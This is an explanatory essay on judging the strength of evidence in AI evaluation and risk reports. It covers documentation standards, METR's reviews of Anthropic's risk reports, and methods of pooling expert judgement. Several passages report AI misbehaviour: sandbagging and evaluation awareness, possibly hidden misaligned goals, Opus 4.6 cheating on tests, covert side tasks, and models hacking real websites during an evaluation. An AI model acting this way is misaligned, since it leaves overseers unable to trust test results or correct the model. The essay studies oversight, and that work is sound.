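In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) concentrate on the circumstances of a test. They want evaluators to justify their methods and state their assumptions and limitations. They also want reports to include who the evaluators were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer selected and paid them, and whether anyone independent reviewed the work. Many of these details affect the strength of the evidence, though strength isn't one of the headings. For example, a reader who suspects that a developer chose a friendly tester needs to know how the developer selected and paid the tester.

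Evaluation reports tend to give more information about their limitations than about access, resources, selection or payment. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal and 2 for comprehensive. The average score was 1.30 for limitations, 0.56 for assumptions, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for selection and payment.

The distinction between limitations and assumptions matters because readers can't tell from a limitation alone how much to discount the result. "We had only three days" is a limitation, while "We assume that a model with this ability would have shown it within three days" is an assumption that a reviewer can dispute. Staufer and colleagues also ask for conditions under which the findings expire, such as substantial further training of the model.

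*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents an online tool that gathers published benchmark results and flags what is missing from them. For each result, the tool indicates whether others could repeat the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether the score is comparable with others.

They also interviewed people who use such results (ten or twelve; the paper gives both numbers). The policy interviewees stressed that policymakers need clear takeaways because they have little time to piece together technical details. The tool therefore opens in a summary view, and researchers can switch to a more detailed one. Where the detailed view lists a missing setting, the summary has the sentence "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Each benchmark also has short notes on what it measures, its main caveat and its intended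 use.

Interviewees mostly liked the tool, and one policy specialist was enthusiastic about the time it saved. Their approval doesn't show that they understood the summaries, and Reuel and colleagues had not yet tested the tool systematically with users. They leave readers to decide whether a score is good enough for a given purpose, and they warn that developers may present complete documentation as proof of a good evaluation.

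The tool's collection is broader and more recent than the three reports scored under STREAM. It holds about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 98.2 per cent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Several organisations had reported the same measure in 181 cases, and in 94 of these the scores differed by more than the tool's 5 per cent threshold. GPT-5's reported scores on one mathematics benchmark ranged from 84.7 to 98.9 per cent. When several organisations reported a score, the setup often seems to have affected the result.

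### Matching the evidence to the claim

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) starts with the kind of claim an outside evaluator wants to support. Each kind needs a different harness, the software that gives a model its instructions, tools, memory and chances to retry.

| Claim | Suitable harness | Evidence to report |
|---|---|---|
| The system can do a certain kind of task | The strongest credible setup that a capable user would have | The tools, guidance, effort and cost, and why the setup is a fair stand-in for the claim |
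| One system outperforms another | A shared harness, or a fixed set chosen beforehand, with the same tasks, scoring and budget | The shared conditions, the cost and the known limitations |
| The safeguards are sufficient | One built for the strongest credible attack by the relevant kind of attacker | The safeguards tested, the method of attack, and the effort allowed |

The table has no row for "the system cannot do this", which is the claim behind many decisions to release a model. That claim needs at least the strong setup in the first row, and some reason to think a stronger one wouldn't change the result. OpenAI cites a cyberattack exercise in which the UK's AI Security Institute raised a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising at the highest budget. In such cases OpenAI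 wants evaluators to describe the result as a lower bound on the model's ability. A lower bound can be strong evidence that a model can do something, but it is much weaker evidence that the model can't do more.

OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success. If a model succeeds in 2 per cent of attempts and each attempt costs $5, an attacker can expect to pay about $250 per success. A report that says only that the model failed 98 per cent of the time is accurate, but it could reassure an executive who would be alarmed by the $250 figure.

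Beside each headline score, evaluators should explain how they checked for cheating, refusals, contamination, broken tasks and sandbagging. OpenAI gives the example of an Apollo Research test that suggested to GPT-5.5 that high scores might block its release. The model still answered almost everything correctly, which is evidence against sandbagging. But its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of treating the task as an alignment test in 52 per cent of the samples, and in none of the comparison samples. Reporting both findings is good practice, though readers still have to judge how much the second weakens the first.

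OpenAI has an interest in how outsiders test its models, and it asks them to use its own product, Codex, as a minimum harness. That request is reasonable for capability tests, because a weak harness would understate what users can do with the model. The request doesn't cover tests of how a model tends to behave.

### Showing confidence to an executive

An executive deciding on a release may have little technical background and no time to read 28 criteria. Barrett and colleagues recommend showing executives the confidence in a safety case visually where possible, rather than in text.

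They also explain why a confidence figure needs its claim beside it. A weather forecaster who is right 19 times in 20 when she predicts sun can add that she is 95 per cent confident in that forecast. The 95 per cent describes how reliable her forecasting is, while the forecast itself is sun. Forecasts and safety claims may also contain probabilities of their own. A developer could claim with low confidence that a model poses no cyber risk, or make the more modest claim, with higher confidence, that the probability of damage above a certain sum is below a certain percentage. If these claims were made about two different models, an executive who saw only the confidence figures might prefer the second model, although the figures are for different claims.

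A single dial would have the same fault and would also merge the probability of the claim with the strength of the new evidence. Separate marks for each, under a sentence stating the claim, would be safer. However, in the burglary experiment by Martire's group, a mark on a line misled more readers than a plain number did, so a company should test its display on some executives before relying on it.

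### Rewriting "no evidence of dangerous capability"

A developer might write in a model report, "Testing found no evidence of dangerous capability." Readers couldn't tell which capability the developer meant, or whether good tests gave evidence against it or poor tests would have missed it.

Suppose the developer wanted to know whether its model could troubleshoot virology experiments as well as an expert. Two engineers spent eight days on one test of 60 open-ended problems and gave the model a search tool but no extra training. They had agreed with an outside reviewer that a score below 45 per cent, the average for graduate students, would count as evidence that the model lacks the skill. The model solved 15 problems, got 36 wrong and refused to answer nine.

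The score is 25 per cent, with a 95 per cent Wilson interval from about 16 to 37 per cent, entirely below the threshold. Even if the model had solved all nine problems it refused, it would have scored only 40 per cent.

Before the test, the engineers judged that a model without the skill would score below 45 per cent nine times in ten, and a model with the skill would do so one time in ten. The low score therefore has a likelihood ratio of 9. If a capable model has a one in five chance of hiding its skill, its probability of a low score rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.28, and the ratio falls to about 3.

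| Element | In this case |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model can't troubleshoot virology experiments as well as an expert |
| Direction | For the claim |
| Strength | A likelihood ratio of about 3 to 9 |
| Amount of evidence | One test with 60 problems, eight days' work and no extra training |
| Main limitation | The model may have hidden its skill |
| What would change the judgement | A score of 45 per cent or more after training on similar problems |

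For an executive, the developer could write:

> One 60-problem test provides weak evidence that this model lacks an expert's skill at troubleshooting virology experiments. However, the model may have deliberately performed below its ability, and we would drop this view if it scored well after extra training.

This version leaves out the likelihood ratio, which a busy reader could mistake for the odds that the model lacks the skill. It also avoids the phrase "weak evidence", which readers can misinterpret.

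A technical reader needs the numbers and where they came from:

> We tested the claim that the model can't troubleshoot virology experiments as well as an expert. It solved 15 of 60 open-ended problems (25 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 16 to 37). Before testing, we agreed with an outside reviewer that a score below 45 per cent, the average for graduate students, would favour the claim. We think such a score is about 9 times as probable from a model that lacks the skill as from one that has it, or about 3 times if there is a one in five chance that a capable model would hide it. These ratios are our judgement, because we had no reference model known to have the skill. This was our only test of the skill. Two engineers spent eight days on the test and gave the model a search tool but no extra training. The model refused nine problems, but solving all nine would have raised its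 score only to 40 per cent. The main weakness of this result is that we didn't check for deliberate underperformance. We will withdraw our conclusion if a version trained on similar problems scores 45 per cent or more.

Neither version gives the probability that the model lacks the skill. If the executive wants that probability, the developer should give it in a separate sentence, along with the developer's estimate before the test: "We thought this 80 per cent likely before the test, and we now think it 93 to 97 per cent likely." An executive who thought it 50 per cent likely before the test can apply the same ratios and get 76 to 90 per cent.

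If the model had refused 50 of the 60 problems, its score would still have been low, and the developer could have written that testing found no evidence of dangerous capability. But a model with the skill would then have been almost as likely to score that low as one without it. GRADE has separate wording for evidence too poor to support a conclusion, and the developer needs similar wording here: "The model refused most of the problems, so we still don't know whether it has an expert's skill at troubleshooting virology experiments."

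## When reviewers accept a conclusion but not the evidence for it

An outside reviewer can believe a developer's conclusion and still think the developer's evidence doesn't support it. METR (2026) took this position when it reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report, a document in which a developer uses evidence to argue that its models pose a stated level of risk. METR agreed that the risk in question was very low, but judged the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only that evidence.

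Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers four kinds of catastrophic risk, and METR reviewed the part about AI models that automate research and development (R&D). Such models might speed up technology enough to upset the balance of power between countries or, if they had dangerous goals, cause catastrophic harm themselves. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher there. The company treated AI research as an early proxy for other fields and concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated R&D in any field was very low.

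### How METR rates a report

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) rates each major claim on three questions.

- Adequacy of information: did Anthropic explain its evidence clearly, or could it easily have removed an ambiguity by sharing more?
- Analytical rigour: does the reasoning support the claim, and does the report judge the strength of its own evidence correctly?
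- Agreement: does evidence in the report or from other sources strongly support the claim?

METR also labels each objection by its effect on the report's key conclusion. A minor issue is very unlikely to change that conclusion. A significant issue makes some claim meaningfully less certain but does not change the conclusion, and a critical issue would probably affect the conclusion. METR found no critical issues. The ratings below come from an updated version of the review, which assumes that Anthropic will make certain corrections.

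| Claim | Analytical rigour | Adequacy of information | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, the point of fully automating R&D in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not rated | Uncertain |
| The risk is very low that Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model will cause a catastrophe by automating R&D, whatever the field | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
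| The same would hold if all AI developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not rated | Agree |
| If Anthropic becomes less sure that the model lacks this ability, its risk reports must become more comprehensive | Sufficient | Not rated | Agree |

The second row is the most informative. METR accepts Anthropic's premise about the model and its conclusion about the risk, but doubts the step from one to the other. Anthropic gave no explicit argument that AI would automate AI research before other dangerous fields. METR thinks it probably would, but wants evidence, such as comparisons between models and human experts in several fields. METR also points out that AI progress could speed up enormously without full automation, for example if models did all the engineering and ran and analysed all the experiments while people only chose the research direction.

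Anthropic's own wording varies in strength too. The executive summary says Opus 4.6 is "far from being able to fully automate" such work, while the main-text passage that METR quotes says only that the model is "not at (or very close to)" that point. The summary also calls the risk "very low", while the passage calls it "low for the time being". An executive who read only the summary would have seen the stronger version of both claims.

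### The survey of 16 employees

Because its tests had become too easy, Anthropic relied mainly on its staff survey, with 16 respondents. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. Anthropic then contacted the five people whose answers implied a higher risk to clarify what they had meant.

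| Answer | At first | After the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Already possible | 2 | 0 |
| Likely within three months | 3 | 0 |
| Unlikely within three months (under 50%) | 11 | 15 |
| No direct answer | 0 | 1 |

The lowest answer in the survey was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. Anthropic could have reported the same result if all 16 employees had put the chance at 40 per cent, so the survey cannot establish that the chance is very low. METR rates this a significant issue and suggests adding an option for chances below 1 per cent, or letting people write in any percentage.

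Anthropic explained that the five had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR worried that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It saw only summaries of the conversations, but found no reason in them to suspect strong pressure and rated the issue minor.

The follow-up could bias the result even without pressure. Some of the eleven people who first answered "unlikely" may also have misread the question, perhaps by imagining a harder threshold, but Anthropic didn't follow up with them. The follow-up could therefore reduce the number of worrying answers but not increase it. Anthropic did at least publish the first answers in the model's system card, so a careful reader can allow for this.

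One of the five never directly answered the question as Anthropic intended it. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but in its risk report it counted the missing answer as a negative and stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR called this a significant issue in its original review. The accurate summary was that fifteen people put the chance below 50 per cent and one didn't answer.

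METR also objected to the survey's framing. Staff learned from its title and opening sentence that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, a level that requires stricter safeguards. The crucial question appeared in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months, which might have encouraged people to understate what the model could do. METR rated the framing and the small number of respondents as minor issues.

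A larger and better-worded survey would still depend on employees' ability to judge what AI can do. METR doubts that ability because of its own randomised trials. In its 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on tasks that METR had randomly assigned to be done with or without AI tools. They expected the tools to make them about 24 per cent faster, and afterwards believed they had been about 20 per cent faster. In fact, they took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI.

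That result may not hold for tools newer than those of early 2025, but the relevant finding here is that the developers overestimated how much AI helped them. If Anthropic's staff made the same mistake, their "unlikely" answers would be more reassuring than they look. But the trial asked people how fast they had worked, while the survey asked them to forecast what a model could do with better tools. METR was especially sceptical of such forecasts from people who hadn't used the model much. The trial is therefore a reason to treat the survey as weaker evidence, but not to correct its answers in either direction.

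Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) itself surveyed 349 technical workers about how they used AI tools, so its objection isn't to surveys in general.

### Where the agreement came from

Besides the report, METR had private material from Anthropic, including an analysis of how staff used the model and examples of its mistakes. METR considered this meaningful further evidence that the risk was lower, but still not enough to call it very low. METR concluded that the risk was very low because of its own test results and because people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of research.

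A hypothetical example shows what "METR agrees" leaves out. Suppose a reviewer starts with odds of 4 to 1 (a probability of 80 per cent) that the model can't automate research. The developer's report has a likelihood ratio of 2 for that claim, and the outside evidence has a likelihood ratio of 20.

| Evidence used | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| The developer's report | 8 to 1 | 89% |
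| The outside evidence | 80 to 1 | 98.8% |
| Both | 160 to 1 | 99.4% |

A reader who hears only that the reviewer agrees may think the report justified the final 99.4 per cent. That mistake would matter most for the next model. A model has no record of months of trouble-free public use on the day it is released, so a similar report would leave the reviewer at 89 per cent. METR's outside evidence arrived too late to inform the release of Opus 4.6, and METR notes that the review doesn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model.

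The reader may also count evidence twice. Someone who already knows METR's test results and the record of public use knows most of what METR's agreement is based on. Hearing that METR agrees should change her mind very little, unless she thinks METR interpreted those facts better than she did or learned something important from the private material.

METR's severity labels can mislead in the same way. An issue is critical only if it would probably affect the key conclusion. Because METR had other reasons to believe that conclusion, even a serious flaw in Anthropic's argument could count as merely significant. METR acknowledges that without the outside evidence it would have asked for much more information, and would have called some issues critical if Anthropic hadn't then supplied enough. "No critical issues" therefore doesn't mean the report's evidence was nearly good enough. A second label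 could show how much each flaw would matter if the report were the only evidence.

### The same agreement in two earlier reviews

METR had reviewed two earlier Anthropic reports, both on sabotage risk, the risk that a model acts on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. In all three reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk and found no critical issues, but its opinion of the evidence varied greatly.

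| Report reviewed | Conclusion METR agreed with | METR's view of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot report on sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | Risk is very low | Rigorous enough in total to support the conclusion |
| Report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Risk is very low but not negligible | Several supporting claims are weak without more work, and METR would be less confident without weeks of public use |
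| Automated R&D section, February 2026 | Risk is very low | Inadequate, and METR would probably disagree if it had only this evidence |

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also raised objections, including that evaluation awareness might have affected the alignment tests more than Anthropic claimed. But it found that the report's evidence supported the conclusion. Samuel Bowman, who co-wrote the pilot report, said in a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, that METR had disagreed on some details but agreed that Anthropic had shown the risk to be very low. That was a fair summary of the pilot review. It would be wrong about the automated R&D review, in which METR agreed that the risk was very low but denied that Anthropic had shown it.

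In its sabotage report for Opus 4.6, Anthropic claimed that its alignment assessment had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) rates the first claim "Agree" and the second "Uncertain". METR accepted that the assessment had found no such evidence, but was unsure whether it would have detected these goals if they existed. A reader needs both ratings to judge the strength of the evidence.

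METR had two main reasons for that uncertainty. It expected models to recognise Anthropic's artificial test scenarios, which would weaken the evidence from good behaviour in them. It also knew of low-severity misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, so the assessment might have missed more. As an example of misaligned behaviour, METR had recorded 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on METR's tests, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though its setup and checks differed between the two models. Such cases are only weak evidence of dangerous goals but better evidence that the assessment could miss misbehaviour.

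Anthropic revised the sabotage report after seeing METR's first draft. METR's second *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) drops two significant issues and six minor ones. It raises its rating of Anthropic's claim that current training methods are relatively unlikely to produce dangerous goals from "Mostly agree" to "Agree", but keeps the claim about hiding goals at "Uncertain". The two significant issues it drops were about how Anthropic had constructed or explained its argument. Several of the remaining issues called for new experiments, such as measuring evaluation awareness and its effect on behaviour, so better wording could not resolve them.

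### What METR could see and publish

METR's opinion is valuable partly because METR could check things that the public could not. For the automated R&D review, Anthropic supplied the survey questions, details of the follow-up, an internal review of the report, and some results from its monitoring for faster AI research. METR could not have found the missing answer or the leading table label from the public report alone.

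Reviewers with private access can also help correct a developer's account. During the pilot review, METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not rewarded or punished the model for what it wrote in its visible reasoning. Such pressure could teach a model to hide its intentions. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic found evidence that it might not have been, so it revised parts of the report.

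METR was less able to check whether the other answers were correct. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's responses, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. It found no substantial inconsistencies, but this is weak evidence because it comes from one person who volunteered or was chosen. METR also could not publish the company's answers or directly verify some estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models.

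Readers have to trust METR when private information settles an objection. In the Opus 4.6 sabotage review, METR marks such issues as "resolved by private correspondence", so readers can at least see where this happened. In one case, Anthropic had reported that the model was much better than earlier ones at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably did worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

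METR published each of its two 2026 reviews in two versions, one assessing the report as METR first received it and the other assessing a revised or expected version. For automated R&D, it sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft review on 14 April, and both versions on 27 April. In the updated version, METR finds no problem with how Anthropic presented its evidence, because it expected the company to disclose the missing answer. That version mentions the miscount only in an appendix. METR recommends the original version, which also shows more clearly what Anthropic's own checks had missed.

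Anthropic could veto publication of both 2026 reviews. A nondisclosure agreement also let it review the text for sensitive information. It requested no redactions to the automated R&D review. In the sabotage review, METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about how Opus 4.6's training differed from its predecessor's. Anthropic let METR disclose that the reviews were under way, so outsiders could have noticed if one never appeared. METR wants future agreements to cover only redactions.

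A developer's veto can make a favourable review weaker evidence, even if the veto is never used. Suppose a reviewer endorses 90 per cent of sound reports and 30 per cent of unsound ones. Its endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of 3 for the claim that a report is sound. If fear of a veto made it endorse 60 per cent of unsound reports, the ratio would fall to 1.5. METR was willing to call Anthropic's evidence inadequate, which suggests that the veto did not soften its judgement much, but readers can't see what it might have written without one.

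METR had more freedom in a separate project, its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control over the report. A developer can therefore protect its secrets without being able to block a reviewer's conclusions.

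### Anthropic's replies and the August report

METR and Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing team both reviewed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). Both reviews accepted the assessed level of risk but questioned some of the arguments and evidence. Bowman and colleagues say they largely agree with the reviews, though they don't endorse every concern and think that more time and discussion could have settled some of the disagreements. They chose to publish without waiting for consensus. They also credit the work with changes to how Anthropic trains its models, intended to make the models' reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

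Anthropic's next Risk Report, in August 2026, raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic also said its research had become significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The speed estimate at least addresses acceleration short of full automation, which METR thought the February argument had overlooked, but Anthropic made the estimate itself.

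The August report did not have a comparable external review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can appoint company directors, has the authority to request one but had not. According to ai.rud.is (2026), a METR staff member spent three weeks in February and March attacking the company's monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. That was a useful outside test of one safeguard, but it did not assess whether the evidence in the August report supported its conclusions.

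The report does include a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Claude shared his concern that Anthropic might unintentionally train models to do well on the measures it uses to assess them. A model's review can identify real problems, but Claude's agreement is a poor substitute for METR's because Anthropic trained Claude and the report is about Anthropic's models.

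Mowshowitz also describes a failure that bears on the outside evidence METR used. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and three incidents involved hacking real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to search its old records. This doesn't show that METR was wrong about Opus 4.6, which it judged partly on months of public use. But the absence of known incidents is strong evidence of safety only if someone would probably have noticed one.

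## Methods for resolving and recording reviewers' disagreements

Suppose two reviewers agree that a low test score favours the claim that a model lacks some capability, but Reviewer A gives the score a likelihood ratio of 2 and Reviewer B gives it a ratio of 50. They would learn more by writing down the two probabilities behind each ratio than by arguing about whether the test was "convincing".

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
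|---|---|---|
| Probability of the low score if the model lacks the capability | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Probability of the low score if the model has it | 0.45 | 0.018 |
| Likelihood ratio | 2 | 50 |

Reviewers A and B disagree only about how often a model with the capability would score this low, and a further test might settle that. Suppose ten independent trials on reference models known to have the capability produced no low scores. B would have given that outcome an 83 per cent chance and A only 0.25 per cent, so A should move much closer to B's view.

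Before running the trials, the reviewers should ask why A chose 0.45. A may accept B's figure for a capable model that tries its best, but think there is a 44 per cent chance that such a model would hide its ability. A's figure would then be 0.44 + 0.56 × 0.018, or 0.45. Trials on cooperative reference models would not test for hiding, so the reviewers would instead need a check for sandbagging, such as training the evaluated model on similar tasks and testing it again.

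Reviewers can also disagree about things other than the strength of the evidence:

- They may have different priors. They can still accept the same likelihood ratio, so the report can give one ratio and both starting points.
- They may read the claim differently. "The model can't help a novice make a pathogen" could mean that it adds nothing to what a search engine provides, or that a novice who uses it will still fail. Rewriting the claim will help here, and more testing won't.
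- They may require different amounts of proof. If both think the claim 95 per cent likely and only one would release the model, they disagree about acceptable risk, which is a question for the decision-maker.

Specialists can misread questions. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked 76 people to predict events on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, including how many crown-of-thorns starfish a survey would count in each two-minute tow. One participant answered 60, apparently after confusing the count with the percentage of coral cover, and changed this to 0.6 during discussion. The survey found 0.14. Averaging the original 60 with other people's answers would have included a mistake as if it were the participant's real estimate.

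### Delphi and IDEA

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to collect expert judgements without letting the most senior person dominate. Each expert receives the same briefing and privately gives an estimate with written reasons. A facilitator circulates a summary of the estimates and arguments without names, the experts revise their answers, and the rounds continue until the answers settle. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that three rounds typically take three to four months.

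An answer that reviewers have settled on isn't necessarily correct. Lorenz and Fritz describe a study in which two panels of human experts estimated how much AI models of increasing ability would help people write malware. Both panels had two rounds, yet their estimates differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points, and one panel's were systematically lower. A reader who saw only one panel's figures could not have known about this difference.

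The IDEA protocol is a variant that doesn't require the experts to agree. Its name stands for its four steps:

1. Investigate. Each person studies the evidence and privately gives a lower limit, an upper limit and a best estimate, with reasons.
2. Discuss. The group sees everyone's answers without names and questions the reasoning, including the case for the opposite view.
3. Estimate. Each person privately gives a second set of figures.
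4. Aggregate. The facilitator combines these figures mathematically.

Wintle, Smith and colleagues tested IDEA on a task much like reviewing an evaluation in *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (2023). Five groups of five people, mostly psychology students and early-career researchers, read 25 published research claims and estimated the chance that a repeat of each study would find the same effect. The repeats had already taken place, and the participants' average estimate was on the correct side of 50 per cent for 84 per cent of the claims.

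Estimates improved modestly after discussion. Of the 625 individual estimates, 254 moved closer to the truth, 121 moved further away and 250 stayed the same. Every group held discussions, so the study can't separate the effect of talking from that of a second look. About a third of the changes were for the worse, which is a good reason to keep the first-round answers on record. Conferring did not make pairs of GRADE raters more consistent.

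In the reef study, the groups' averages were more accurate than the median individual even before discussion. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted who would be accurate, so seniority is a poor reason to let one reviewer settle a dispute.

*Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* recommends using IDEA to review journal articles. IDEA would also be practical for AI evaluations, since the groups in Wintle's study spent only about half an hour on each claim.

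### Weighting reviewers by their record

Averaging gives a careless reviewer as much influence as a careful one. The mathematician Roger Cooke devised a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on calibration questions. These questions come from the experts' own field, and the organiser knows the answers or will soon learn them.

For each question, an expert gives three values, which she thinks the truth has a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance of falling below. If her judgement is good, about nine in ten of the true answers will fall between the outer values. The organiser scores how well her answers fit the expected pattern, which Cooke calls statistical accuracy, and how narrow her ranges are, which he calls informativeness. In a World Health Organization study, *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods*, the analysts weighted each expert by the product of the two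 scores and gave no weight to experts below a cut-off for accuracy. Accuracy scores vary much more than informativeness scores, so an expert gains little from narrow ranges that miss the truth.

In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) compared this method with equal weighting in 49 studies involving 530 experts. They set the weights using about 80 per cent of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weighting had the better combined score in 42 studies. The gain came from narrower ranges, while average statistical accuracy fell from 0.54 to 0.43. Cooke developed both the method and the score used to judge it, though the data are public.

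Critics doubt that anyone can measure expertise well enough to justify weighting experts unequally. *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), a reply to two of these critics, objects that their evaluation did not use these data. The case for at least some kind of check on experts is strong. In four national panels on antibiotic resistance, *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* found two statistically accurate experts in the United Kingdom, one each in France and Italy, and none in Spain.

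Weighting can't correct an error that every expert makes. In *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, Nane and Cooke (2024) looked at where the true answers fell within the ranges given by 20 ice-sheet experts. Differences between questions explained about 55 per cent of the variation, while differences between experts explained less than 2 per cent. On some questions, nearly everybody guessed too low.

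The method is also harder to apply to yes-or-no claims such as "the model has this capability". Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues point out in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (2021) that the evidence for performance weighting comes from questions about measurable quantities, and that reliably scoring people's probabilities for events takes many more calibration questions. An organiser could instead ask reviewers to predict several models' scores on an unpublished test, but a reviewer who predicts scores well may still be a poor judge of whether a model is hiding its ability.

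### Adversarial collaboration

Anonymous rounds may do little for two reviewers who have already argued in public. In an adversarial collaboration, an approach that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman championed, opponents design a test together and write down beforehand the result each expects. A neutral arbiter helps run the test, and the opponents then jointly publish the results and any remaining disagreements.

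The Forecasting Research Institute tried a version of this with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports a median probability of 20 per cent for the concerned group and 0.12 per cent for the sceptics. Neither group moved much towards the other. The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds, but the answer to one of the best they found would on average close only about 5 per cent of the gap.

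This result is discouraging for disputes about the distant future, where little evidence will arrive soon. The dispute between A and B should be easier to resolve, because it concerns a single quantity that they can partly measure within weeks. Writing down their predictions would also prevent either of them from deciding afterwards that the test was irrelevant.

### Panels of simulated experts

Human panels are slow and expensive, so Barrett and colleagues built a Delphi panel from 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They gave each copy one of 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst. The panel answered for up to five rounds and stopped early if the standard deviation of its estimates fell below 10 percentage points. Copies whose answers changed little between rounds counted more toward the final estimate.

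They tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The questions were posted after the model's training data ended, and their outcomes were known by the time of the test. The panel was better calibrated than the website's human forecasters on these questions, partly because it gave less extreme probabilities. The panel was wrong more often when its members disagreed more, but this relationship was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053).

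Better calibration on 100 general questions is weak evidence that the panel can judge AI safety arguments. The panel differed most from the human forecasters on fast-moving political and organisational events, where the model lacked recent information. Giving more weight to members that seldom change their answers is also questionable, since they may be ignoring good arguments.

Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel how likely each of eight doubts about a cyber safety case was to be correct. The panel gave seven of them probabilities between 62 and 73 per cent, and gave the eighth, that models scheme to get around fine-tuning, 19 per cent. Over ten repetitions, each estimate had a standard deviation of only 4 to 7 percentage points. The procedure is therefore repeatable, but a model that misjudges scheming would make the same error each time.

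In a ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz found that first-round estimates differed by an average of 2.4 points between roles played by the same model, and by 4.8 points between models playing the same role. After feedback, the difference between roles fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4. Giving one model fifty roles is therefore closer to asking one reviewer fifty times than to asking fifty reviewers. A panel should include models from several developers, and the spread of its first-round estimates is a better guide to uncertainty than the spread of its final ones.

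Simulated panels may be most useful for finding the source of a disagreement. In the ransomware study, simulated experts estimated much lower ransom payments than human experts did. The briefing gave a 30 per cent chance that a victim would pay and a typical payment of $550,000. The written reasoning showed that most simulated experts had multiplied the two, although the question was about the size of a payment once a victim had decided to pay. With clearer wording, one model's estimates came within 6 per cent of the human median. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, says that simulated experts might replace or supplement human ones, and recommends a structured process in either case.

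### Combining two reviewers' probabilities

Suppose that after discussion one reviewer thinks a claim is 90 per cent likely and another thinks it is 99 per cent likely. The right combined figure depends on what evidence each of them saw.

| What the reviewers saw | Calculation | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|
| The same evidence, which they judge differently | Average of the probabilities | 0.945 |
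| The same evidence, which they judge differently | Average of the log odds: √(9 × 99) ≈ 29.8 to 1 | 0.968 |
| The same evidence, plus one extra test that only the more confident reviewer saw | Use the better-informed figure | 0.99 |
| Independent evidence, from a shared prior of 50% | Multiply the odds: 9 × 99 = 891 to 1 | 0.999 |
| Independent evidence, from a shared prior of 90% | Multiply the likelihood ratios, 1 and 11, by the prior odds of 9 to 1 | 0.99 |

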